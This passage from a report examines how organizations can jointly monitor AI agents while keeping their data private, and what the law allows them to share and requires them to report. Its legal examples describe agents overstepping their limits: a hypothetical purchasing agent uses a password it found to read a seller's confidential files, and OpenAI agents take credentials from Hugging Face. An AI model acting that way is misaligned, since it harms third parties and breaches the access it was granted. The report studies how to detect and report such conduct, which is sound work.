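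Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the model provider doesn't keep their prompts and outputs. These customers are missing from the provider's later analyses. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) says that Anthropic's system for analyzing how people use Claude excludes trusted organizations with such agreements, even from safety investigations. If the manufacturer had such an agreement, a seller that reported a suspicious order months later would have to ask the manufacturer for the transcript, because the provider wouldn't have kept it.

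A provider could still run a detector while it processes each request, and its agreement might allow it to keep the resulting alert. But it couldn't search past requests for something it had only just learned to recognize. Anthropic could scan its transcripts for past break-ins only because someone had kept them.

One compromise is for the provider to keep only a hash of each exchange, with a random value mixed in to prevent guessing of the text, while the deployer keeps the text and the random value. An investigator who later obtained the deployer's copy could use the provider's hash to check whether anyone had changed the text. This would not help if the deployer had deleted its copy, so the group would also need to agree on a minimum retention period.

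### Summaries of usage without the conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns across conversations without having staff read them. It works in four main steps:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private information.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining group.
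4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts see only the descriptions and counts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. They measured Clio's accuracy and privacy separately:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorting 19,476 synthetic conversations into 20 ordinary topics | 94% correct |
| Sorting 19,488 synthetic conversations into 18 harmful topics | 84% correct |
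| Summarizing 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Private information in original conversations | About 10% |
| Private information after the first summaries | About 1.5% |
| Private information in the final descriptions | None found |

"Private" here means that the text could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. The last result is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks, because it may rest on only about 50 descriptions. The privacy test used 5,000 conversations, which would form about 50 groups if each averaged 100 conversations, as the researchers assume when estimating costs. Finding no private text in 50 descriptions is still compatible with a true rate as high as 6%. Another limitation is that a model did the checking, though it was right 98% of the time on a separate test.

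Anthropic used Clio to find a coordinated group of many accounts that were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the group stood out, and Anthropic investigated and removed the accounts. For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. The privacy results in the table therefore don't apply to this version. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

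Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research teams at Stanford and Oxford. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the group descriptions and counts. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the approach can work for agents as well as chats. But the pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and a manufacturer's purchasing agent would normally run through the API.

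Anthropic withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the descriptions in each study. It shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users got around its safeguards. That was sensible for a public release, but another provider would most want those details, so a monitoring group would need a more restricted channel for sharing them.

Errors are also harder to find when nobody can read the original conversations. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Claude's descriptions also sometimes overstate safety issues. A company using such summaries to look for misbehaving agents should let the model answer "nothing notable", or the model will report ordinary work as an anomaly.

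Experts disagree about how well these systems protect privacy. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with the pilot's descriptions and $1,000 in Claude credits. The researchers could not identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues tested a stronger adversary who can add conversations to the data and already knows something about the target. They attacked a local copy of Clio holding about 1,000 conversations, with synthetic medical chats as targets. In a version running on Claude models, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom named a disease in 17% of cases and was right every time. Guesses based on the same facts without Clio would have been right only about a quarter of the time. With 100,000 conversations and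 five known symptoms, the attack worked on 2% of the targets. The researchers left Clio's final privacy check out of these tests, but they tested such checks separately and found that they missed major leaks.

The two results are compatible because the Imperial team worked only from published descriptions. Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical because outsiders don't know a study's questions or dates in advance and the sample comes from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the questions and dates.

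Their objection would be stronger in a monitoring group, because members would know what the group was looking for and a dishonest member could have its own agents generate as many records as it liked. The researchers argue that such systems need formal guarantees instead of layers of filters that each usually work. Another system, Urania, offers such guarantees. The best-known guarantee of this kind is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result.

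## Can organizations detect anomalies jointly without showing each other their data?

Organizations can do this to some extent. Nine sellers can add up their scores for a customer without any of them revealing its own score, and several companies can train one detector without exchanging transcripts. Cryptography hides the inputs to such a calculation, but the result still reveals some information. If it names one unusual customer, that customer loses some privacy even if the group protects everything else.

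Four techniques cover most of what a monitoring group might want to compute:

| Technique | Example question | What stays hidden, and from whom | What gets out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private set intersection** | Which accounts have we both flagged? | Accounts that only one side flagged, from the other side | The matches and the length of each list | Cryptographic work for every item |
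| **Secure aggregation** | How many orders did this customer cancel with all of us? | Each seller's count, from the other sellers and the coordinator | The total | Extra messages, especially when a member drops out |
| **Federated learning** | What does a misbehaving agent look like? | Traces, from everyone outside the company | Changes to the shared model | Many rounds of training |
| **Trusted hardware** | Do these steps at three companies add up to fraud? | All records, from the other members and the machine's operator | Whatever the agreed program releases | Reliance on the chip and its maker |

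### Matching lists of flagged accounts

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that appear on both lists without revealing the rest. In one common method, each party has a secret number, and applying both numbers to an item gives the same result in either order.

Suppose a marketplace and a payment company want to know which accounts they have both flagged. They convert each account name to a number in the same way. In every calculation, they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The marketplace's secret number is 3 and the payment company's is 5.

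1. The marketplace has flagged accounts 4 and 6. It raises each number to the power 3 and sends the remainders, 18 and 9.
2. The payment company raises these to the power 5, gets 3 and 8, and returns them in the same order.
3. The payment company has flagged accounts 4 and 8. It raises each to the power 5 and sends 12 and 16.
4. The marketplace raises these to the power 3, gets 3 and 2, and returns them.

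Both lists now contain a 3, which came from account 4 each time. The marketplace never learns about account 8, and the payment company never learns about account 6. Real systems use numbers too large for anyone to work backwards to the secrets.

This largely prevents the guessing that plain hashes allow, because testing a guess requires both secrets. A dishonest member could still add guesses to its own list, but testing every IPv4 address would require submitting more than four billion items, which the other side would notice. The two can therefore agree on a maximum list length beforehand.

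Comparing lists of flagged accounts takes a moderate amount of computation. If a processor performs 10,000 of these operations a second and each list has a million items, each side needs 200 seconds, which would be fine for a nightly comparison. *CommonSense* (2025), which presents a faster way to compare lists when privacy doesn't matter, notes that the private protocols it considered need far more communication.

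### Adding up counts that nobody sees

Secure aggregation reveals a total but none of the numbers in it. Suppose a customer has cancelled 24, 29 and 22 orders with sellers A, B and C. Each pair of sellers agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. Each seller keeps only the last three digits of its result.

| Seller | Count | Random numbers | Sent to the coordinator |
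|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | + 513 + 208 | 745 |
| B | 29 | − 513 + 871 | 387 |
| C | 22 | − 208 − 871 | 943 |

The three numbers sent add up to 2,075, and the last three digits give the true total, 75. Each random number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The coordinator can't tell from 745 whether seller A had 24 cancellations or 240.

The total is exact, so the nine sellers in the earlier example would catch the faulty purchasing agent as often as if they had shared their scores openly. But they would have to compute a total for every customer they share, because a request for one customer's total would reveal to all nine which customer was under suspicion.

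Nine sellers form 36 pairs, which is manageable, but 1,000 sellers would form 499,500. If seller C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, C's random numbers never cancel and the total is meaningless. Practical protocols let the remaining members reconstruct what is missing, but this requires more messages. The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) credits Kairouz and colleagues with work on secure aggregation across millions of devices, so group size should not be the obstacle.

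### Training one detector in several places

In federated learning, a coordinator sends every member the same starting model. Each member trains it on its own traces and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. The coordinator averages the changes, sends out the new model and repeats the process.

For example, one weight in the detector might set how suspicious a payment to a new account is. A company with 3,000 sessions, several of them fraudulent, raises the weight to 0.8. A company with 1,000 sessions and less fraud raises it to 0.4. Averaging the two values in proportion to session counts gives 0.7. The second company's detector now reflects frauds that company has never experienced, and neither company has sent a transcript.

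Members that share embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, reveal almost as much as if they shared the transcripts themselves. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against sharing them in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*, citing research that recovered nearly the original wording from embeddings.

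### Computing inside trusted hardware

Some questions require the full records. The earlier invoice fraud, for example, comes to light only when someone links the three model providers' steps. A trusted execution environment (an isolated area of a processor) could do the linking:

1. The providers agree on a program that joins steps by trace ID, and each inspects the code.
2. The processor issues a signed statement containing a hash of the program it has loaded.
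3. Each provider checks the statement, then encrypts its records so that only this isolated area can read them.
4. The program joins the steps and releases only an alert, such as "new bank account on an invoice, not confirmed by the supplier".

The program works on decrypted records inside the chip, so it can run far faster than one that computes on encrypted data. But the providers must trust the chip's maker. Attackers can also infer secrets through side channels such as the chip's power consumption. Since all the providers' records are in one place while the program runs, one flaw could expose them all.

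### Why differential privacy conflicts with finding outliers

These four techniques protect the inputs, while differential privacy protects individual records in the published result, usually by adding random noise. Take two datasets that differ in a single record. A calculation is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

P(result in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, second dataset) + δ

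A smaller ε means the two datasets produce more similar results, so each result reveals less about the record. The term δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail.

This works well for findings that don't depend on any one record. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the example of a published link between smoking and lung cancer. The vendor update that raised daily errors from 400 to 600 across 200 clients is similar. If each client reports at most ten errors a day and the group adds enough noise to hide any one client's report at ε = 1, the increase drops from ten standard deviations to about eight, which is still unmistakable. But the group can't publish such totals indefinitely, because the ε values add up. A month of daily totals at ε = 1 gives a combined guarantee of only ε = 30, which is almost worthless.

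An outlier detector has the opposite aim, because its result is supposed to depend on one record. Suppose the record that differs is harmful in the first dataset and harmless in the second, and let S be all the results that raise an alarm about it. The probability of an alarm is then the detection rate for the first dataset and the false-positive rate for the second. Putting these into the definition gives:

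detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) sets out this bound. With ε = 1, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the detection rate is at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or 0.27%. Flagging one record in 1,000 at random would catch 0.1% of anomalies. The limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so a better algorithm can't exceed it while meeting that definition.

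If the datasets differ in several records, each one multiplies the bound by another e^ε. For five records at ε = 1, the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148 and the limit is about 15%. The limits at a false-positive rate of 0.1% are:

| ε | One record | Five records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.74% | No practical limit |
| 4 | 5.5% | No practical limit |

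*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the idea to the 2020 US census, uses the same bound to measure how well a person's information is protected from a snoop who tries to infer it. The bound applies to anyone who uses the published result, so a guarantee strong enough to stop a snoop also stops a security team from making the same inference.

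Both privacy and detection depend on what counts as a record. If a record is a single cancelled order, the nine sellers can publish noisy totals at ε = 1 and still catch the faulty agent almost as often as with exact totals. The noise is typically one or two cancellations, while harmless customers' totals vary by about 12. But this hides only whether a customer cancelled one particular order. If a record is everything one customer did, the protection covers all of that activity, and the 0.27% limit applies.

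The differential privacy guarantee covers only what an organization releases. Companies can use differential privacy to train a detector jointly, and each can then score its own records internally without publishing the scores. A seller that finds a suspicious customer this way can act on its own. If it names the customer to the other sellers, that is ordinary data sharing, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

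Private training can even improve a detector. In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) explain that a model may memorize outliers in its training data and then treat them as normal. The noise added in private training prevents this. They mixed images of letters into a set of handwritten digits and tested how well a model could pick out the letters. When 10% of the images were letters, noise raised the score from 72 to 97 out of 100. When only 0.1% were letters, the score without noise was already 99.9, and the same amount of noise reduced it to 90. Harmful agent sessions are probably much closer to the second case, so a monitoring group can't count on a large gain.

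### Giving outliers less privacy

Researchers have known about this conflict for over a decade. Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, called outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". Their system counts the outliers in a part of the data instead of naming them. The sellers could learn from a count that their problem was growing, but not which agent to investigate.

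*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) changes the definition of privacy instead. In its experiments, a record is an anomaly if very few others resemble it. The new definition, called sensitive privacy, gives the full privacy guarantee to every record that is normal or would become normal if a small number of records were added or removed. Other records get less protection the more unusual they are.

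They compared the two definitions at ε = 0.1 on a set of 284,807 credit card transactions, 103 of which were anomalies in this statistical sense. The best possible method under ordinary differential privacy identified 52.5% of them, hardly better than tossing a coin. It also misclassified 47.5% of randomly chosen transaction values, nearly all of which were absent from the data. The two figures match the bound, since e^0.1 × 47.5% = 52.5%. Under sensitive privacy, the detection rate was 99.7%.

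Results were weaker on smaller datasets. Among 3,772 thyroid patients, the relaxed method found 90% of the anomalies, but only 31% of the records it flagged were anomalies. Few records resemble one another in a small dataset, so it is harder to tell an outlier from a normal record without revealing something about its neighbours. A monitoring group with only a few hundred agents would probably have the same difficulty.

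The main objection is that an honest seller new to a marketplace loses as much privacy as a fraudulent one with equally unusual behaviour. Asif and colleagues also assume that a trusted party holds all the data, which the group wanted to avoid, though they suggest replacing that party with a joint cryptographic calculation.

*DPOAD* (2022) reviews several other relaxations and finds that they generally suit only limited cases. One requires the data's owner to know the outliers already and remove them. *DPOAD*'s own method gives the full guarantee to a chosen percentage of the data, so some records do not receive it.

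### A test on money laundering

Money laundering resembles the agent problem because criminals spread transfers over many banks so that each bank's share looks ordinary. In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, tested several ways of detecting laundering jointly.

The project used synthetic data covering two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers inserted two kinds of money laundering. In one, money passes through layers of accounts at different institutions. In the other, criminals split cash into deposits below the amount that banks must report. The researchers compared conventional rules with machine learning, including a model that analyses the network of payments.

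The team originally planned to use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, for everything. The encrypted data was too large even for machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory, so the team encrypted only names and account details and added random noise to the payment records. It didn't test private set intersection.

| Arrangement | Launderers detected | Fewer false positives than rules alone |
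|---|---|---|
| Rules, each institution alone | Up to 25% | (comparison) |
| Machine learning, each institution alone | More than 50% | About 40% |
| Protected data pooled within each country | About 60% | Nearly 80% |
| National pools, with federated learning across borders | 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning only, no pooling | Slightly under 70% | 40% |
| Protected data pooled across all countries | About 75% | 80% |

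BIS reports that machine learning on pooled data found up to three times as many launderers as rules applied at separate institutions. Much of the gain came from the better algorithm, since an institution that switched from rules to machine learning without sharing data would detect more than twice as many. Pooling across borders then raised the detection rate from somewhat above 50% to about 75%. The best model reached about 80% on unprotected data, so the privacy measures lowered the rate by roughly five percentage points.

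Federated learning without pooling produced no fewer false positives than machine learning at separate institutions, and its detection rate is uncertain. The same report says elsewhere that it found twice as many launderers as the rules did, which would put the rate nearer 50%. Each institution had a better detector but could still apply it only to its own payments, so it often missed the links between launderers. A federated detector would have the same weakness with the invoice fraud, because each of the three providers would still see only one harmless step, even if all of them had learned what such frauds look like.

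The synthetic data probably made joint detection easier than it would be in practice. Every institution used the same data format, no fields were missing and the criminals' methods never changed. The researchers also chose laundering schemes that span institutions, which favours pooling. BIS concluded that the approach needed real-world pilots. In July 2025, BIS announced a second phase of *Project Aurora* and asked outside organizations for case studies of these technologies in use.

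### Federated detectors for agents

Yu and colleagues tested joint detection directly on agent traces. Their system, FGLGuard, examines tasks in which several agents exchange messages. It treats the agents as a network and scores each agent's risk partly from what its neighbours wrote. Four simulated operators trained the detector together without pooling their traces.

The scores below give the chance that a detector ranks a random unsafe task above a random safe one, so guessing would score 50%. The first two columns are for an existing detector called G-Safeguard.

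| Test set | Trained on other data | Trained on pooled data | FGLGuard, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 51.2% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| R-Judge | 63.0% | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| AgentDojo | 60.5% | 67.6% | 68.0% |

The first column supports the earlier evidence that a detector trained in one setting may fail in another. The results also suggest that these operators lost little by not pooling their data. When the four operators did different kinds of work, the federated detector scored within three percentage points of one trained on everybody's data. The third column doesn't show that keeping data apart improves detection, because FGLGuard's design also differs from G-Safeguard's.

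FGLGuard also reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks by 43% in live tests. But the detection tests allowed it to flag up to 10% of harmless tasks. At that rate, a group that handles 10 million sessions a day could get a million false alarms daily. The labels are another weakness, since a language model decided which Agent-SafetyBench tasks were unsafe, and a second model agreed with it only moderately.

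The system shares slightly more data than its summary suggests. To set the alarm threshold, each operator sends the coordinator a risk score and a safe-or-unsafe label for every task in a validation set. The coordinator therefore learns what fraction of each operator's validation tasks were unsafe, which a company might not want to disclose.

Two smaller studies had similar results. Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, trained a simple detector for prompts meant to hijack a model, and found that the federated version performed about as well as a centralized one on a small dataset. *FedMon* (2025) looks for anomalies in server activity instead of text, and its accuracy improved when three clusters of servers trained together. All three clusters were simulated on one computer and ran the same standard software, so they were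 far more alike than the servers of three companies would be.

### Problems that remain when the data is hidden

**The members must agree on what to compute.** Suppose one of the nine sellers counts returned goods as cancellations. If the sellers exchanged records, someone would probably notice, but a secure total hides the mistake. BIS expects a detector to be less accurate when institutions collect and process data differently, and recommends common standards and quality checks. Before they start, the sellers could also run their counting software on the same 100 sample orders and compare the answers.

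**Normal behaviour differs between members.** Twenty cancellations may be routine for a seller of standard bearings but alarming for one that makes parts to order. Each seller can score its counts against its own baseline before the members add their scores together. In federated learning, a large member can dominate the average. Yu and colleagues gave each type of work equal weight, which raised scores by 8.4 percentage points on R-Judge and 7.0 on AgentDojo.

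**A participant can submit false data.** The nine sellers raise an alert when a customer's scores add up to more than 9.27. If one seller reports a false score of 10 for a harmless customer, the chance of an alert rises from 0.1% to about 60%. Capping each score at 3 would reduce that to 1.3%, but it would also hide a real problem concentrated at one seller. Since nobody sees the scores, each seller would have to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a score is within the cap without revealing it, but can't show that the score is true.

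Federated learning has the same problem with false updates. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a small detector in advance on examples of honest and malicious updates, then uses it to check what each participant sends. But the detector has to examine each update individually, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. To combine the check with secure aggregation, a group would have to run it inside trusted hardware or through a cryptographic protocol that requires more computation.

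**Model updates can leak data.** BIS warns that an attacker might reconstruct the original records from the updates. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by hiding each member's update, but the combined model may still have memorized some of the training data. Adding noise during training limits this memorization but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

**Someone has to investigate the alarm.** When the faulty agent's total crosses the threshold, each seller's own records still look normal. In its experiment, BIS made no assumption about who would receive the flags. It also points out that a flag can lead to anything from inconvenience to exclusion from financial services, so institutions must be able to explain how they reached a result. A customer can hardly contest an alarm if nobody can show the evidence for it.

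The sellers could agree to open their records on a customer only after an alert. If they share 5,000 customers, five of whom have faulty agents, they would expect to flag about two customers with faulty agents and five harmless ones each quarter. Investigators would then read the order histories of about seven customers instead of 5,000. Nearly all customers would have much more privacy, but nine companies would still compare their records on the five harmless customers.

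## What does the law permit, and what does it require to be reported?

Before a company warns another about a customer's agent, it has to know that the warning is legal. Suppose P-7, the manufacturer's purchasing agent, finds a password on a public web page, uses it to log in to a seller's staff portal, and reads the seller's confidential price lists. The model provider notices the next day and wants to send the seller the session transcript. The manufacturer is in Germany, while the provider and the seller are in the United States. The transcript includes the highest price the manufacturer would pay, the name and email address of its purchasing clerk, and P-7's messages to a salesperson at another company.

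The provider could probably send a short warning lawfully. The full transcript is much harder to justify.

### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, such as the clerk's and the salesperson's details. It doesn't protect the manufacturer's price limit, which is confidential but isn't about a person.

A provider that runs a model for a business customer is normally that customer's processor, which may use personal data only as the customer instructs. If it sends the transcript to the seller on its own initiative, it becomes responsible for the disclosure and needs its own legal basis. The likeliest basis is "legitimate interests", which has three conditions:

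1. The provider or someone else has a legitimate interest. The seller's interest in securing its portal counts.
2. The disclosure is necessary for that interest.
3. The rights and interests of the people in the data don't outweigh it.

Recital 49 in the GDPR's preamble helps with the first condition by recognizing network security as a legitimate interest when the use of data is strictly necessary and proportionate. It names public authorities, emergency response teams, network operators and security vendors but not model providers, which can still rely on the general rule.

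The full transcript would probably fail the second condition because it includes the clerk's email address and the messages to another company's salesperson, which the seller doesn't need to fix the vulnerability. The seller does need the time of the login, the account, the exposed password and a list of the files P-7 opened.

Under a separate rule, purpose limitation, anyone who reuses personal data for a new purpose must normally check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. They must consider how closely the two are linked, how sensitive the data is and what could happen to the people concerned. Investigating a break-in that happened during the purchase is fairly close to the original purpose, but using the transcript to train another company's detector is much further from it. A transcript from a pharmacy's agent would be even harder to share, because legitimate interests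 alone don't permit the use of health data.

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data abroad. The manufacturer may already send its prompts to the provider under standard contractual clauses, terms the European Commission has approved for such transfers. When the provider is a processor, the clauses generally let it pass personal data to a third party only on the manufacturer's documented instructions. They add further conditions if the third party is outside the EU.

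Removing the personal data first would avoid most of these problems, provided that the remaining details don't identify anyone.

### US communications law and private contracts

In the United States, the main obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with some exceptions. Companies can generally give other records, such as times and account identifiers, to another private company but not to the government. The provider could therefore share trace metadata more easily than the transcript.

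How the 1986 Act applies to a model provider is unsettled. The provider may be a remote computing service, because it only processes the manufacturer's text. Or it may be the recipient of that text, because the manufacturer's software writes to it, in which case the provider can itself consent to disclosure. A cautious provider would assume that the restriction applies and ask for the manufacturer's consent. The Act also lets a provider disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property, but not the seller's.

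Uncertainty alone may stop a company from sharing. *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* notes that plaintiffs frequently use wiretapping laws to bring class actions over common online practices.

Contracts also restrict disclosure. A typical confidentiality clause lets the provider disclose a customer's information when the law compels it to, but this doesn't cover a voluntary warning to the seller. The simplest remedy is to agree on an exception beforehand. The manufacturer's contract could let the provider send specified records to any organization that its agent appears to have harmed.

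OpenAI had fewer of these difficulties in July because it was both the provider and the deployer. It had the right to share its agents' instructions and reasoning text, although the agents' files also contained other people's credentials.

### The US law that encourages sharing

Companies worried about sharing threat information before AI agents existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* lists several fears from before the current law, including that information given to the government could become public or that regulators could use it in a case against the company that supplied it.

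The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to reduce those fears. Under the U.S. Code, companies may share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another or the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, and exempts the information from federal and state disclosure requirements. A separate law lets US banks share suspicions of money laundering.

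To get these protections, a company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and remove any information it knows to be personal, unless that information is directly related to the threat. According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), sharing that doesn't meet the Act's requirements isn't automatically illegal, but it doesn't get its protections.

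The Act would let the provider tell the seller about P-7's login without first settling whether the Stored Communications Act applies. But an indicator includes only information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat or vulnerability. The guidance gives examples such as network addresses that send malicious traffic and the types of engineering files that an intruder took. Background can also qualify if it is needed to explain the method. The few steps P-7 took to find the password and log in would probably count, but its price limit would not.

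The Act doesn't override the GDPR or private contracts, so the provider would still have to comply with its confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer.

### What if there is no attacker?

The 2015 Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition does not require a human attacker or malicious intent. Some kinds of indicator, such as reconnaissance, must be "malicious", but others, such as a method of defeating a security control, need not be.

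OpenAI's agents therefore fit the definition, even though nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. So would an agent that attacks a real company because an evaluator accidentally gave a fictional target that company's name, since only the evaluator authorized the attack.

The faulty purchasing agent that cancels too many orders probably doesn't fit the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat, because it does only what the marketplace lets customers do. Guidance from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice excludes authorized activity that incidentally causes harm, such as heavy use of bandwidth. The Act also excludes actions that violate only consumer terms of service.

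In the EU, Article 29 of the NIS2 Directive requires member states to ensure that organizations can voluntarily exchange cybersecurity information. It applies mainly to organizations that the directive classes as essential or important, such as energy companies and cloud providers, but others can take part where relevant. The information covered includes threats, vulnerabilities, indicators of compromise and near misses, which are events that could have compromised a system but didn't.

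NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. The definition does not require intent, so it covers accidents as well as attacks. Unlike the US Act, Article 29 does not give companies immunity from lawsuits, and they must still follow the GDPR. NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws. Member states had until October 17, 2024, to pass these laws, and many missed the deadline.

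Neither text was written with agents in mind, so the answers below are readings of the definitions rather than settled law:

| Event | US Act of 2015 | NIS2, Article 29 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take credentials from Hugging Face | Covered | Covered |
| P-7 uses an exposed password to read price lists | Covered | Covered |
| A faulty agent cancels too many orders | Probably not | Probably not |
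| Sellers' agents keep prices high without communicating | No | No |

Both laws help most with break-ins and much less with weak signals, such as the nine sellers' cancellation counts, where joint detection can add the most.

Congress could widen the US definitions. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group that companies use to share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add others, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs.

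### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act was in force in early December 2026 under a temporary extension. It first expired on September 30, 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) reports that Congress revived it on November 12, 2025, through January 30, 2026. Later extensions moved the expiration date to September 30, 2026, and then to December 11.

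The short extensions have come in government funding laws. On December 3, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing for another temporary funding law that would last until March 31 and could extend the Act again.

A longer renewal has support from both parties. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a provision in the House's annual defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate hadn't begun floor debate on its own version by early November. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

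Sources disagree about how much a lapse would matter. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies might become less willing to share, and that the market for providing cybersecurity services to other companies might collapse. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. This deterrent would matter more to a group formed to monitor agents than to companies that have exchanged indicators for years.

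If the Act lapsed, it would still protect sharing that took place before it expired, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

### Would shared monitoring break antitrust law?

Antitrust law is a small concern when a model provider warns a seller, because the two don't compete. It matters more when nine competing sellers, or several competing model providers, pool their records.

In a 2014 policy statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical, unlike a competitor's current prices or business plans. Mayer Brown suggested that companies return to this statement while the 2015 Act was not in force.

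The 2015 Act goes further by exempting exchanges of threat indicators from antitrust law, but it doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of prices and customer lists. The nine sellers' cancellation counts are probably not threat indicators, so the exemption wouldn't apply. Sharing the counts wouldn't necessarily be illegal, but an agreement among all nine to stop serving the manufacturer could look like a boycott. Each seller would be safer deciding independently how to respond to an alert. Secure aggregation would keep the counts private but wouldn't reduce the legal risk of a joint refusal.

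In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an exemption with a different purpose. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), his proposal to slow AI development included a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading AI companies could coordinate on safety standards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that others could see this as "moat digging", an attempt by established companies to protect themselves from new competitors.

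Ferguson's objection is stronger against joint standards than against shared warnings. If the largest companies agree on what every model must do before release, they may choose requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Telling a rival that an agent is using stolen credentials doesn't limit competition in that way. A group that exchanged only indicators could probably operate without Amodei's waiver, at least while the 2015 Act is in force.

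However, the objection would apply to a monitoring group that controlled access to the market. If a marketplace admitted only agents whose providers belonged to the group, and the largest providers set the membership fee, a small provider could lose its customers even if it had never had a harmful agent.

### Who has to report an incident, and to whom?

The sharing laws let a company decide whether to share information. Reporting laws make some disclosures mandatory, but most of them require the report to go to a government office instead of the organization the agent harmed.

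| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | The same definition | A new state office | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| **EU, AI Act** | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, or 2–15 days under a voluntary code | In force |
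| **EU, NIS2** | A significant incident at a regulated organization | A national authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72 | In force through national laws |
| **US, critical infrastructure rule** | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organization | The federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours | Under White House review in November 2026 |
| **Australia, proposed** | An incident involving a rogue agent | The affected organization and the Australian Signals Directorate | Not announced | Planned legislation |

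California has a shorter deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must report these to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law firm O'Melveny gives the maximum penalty for a large developer as $1 million per violation.

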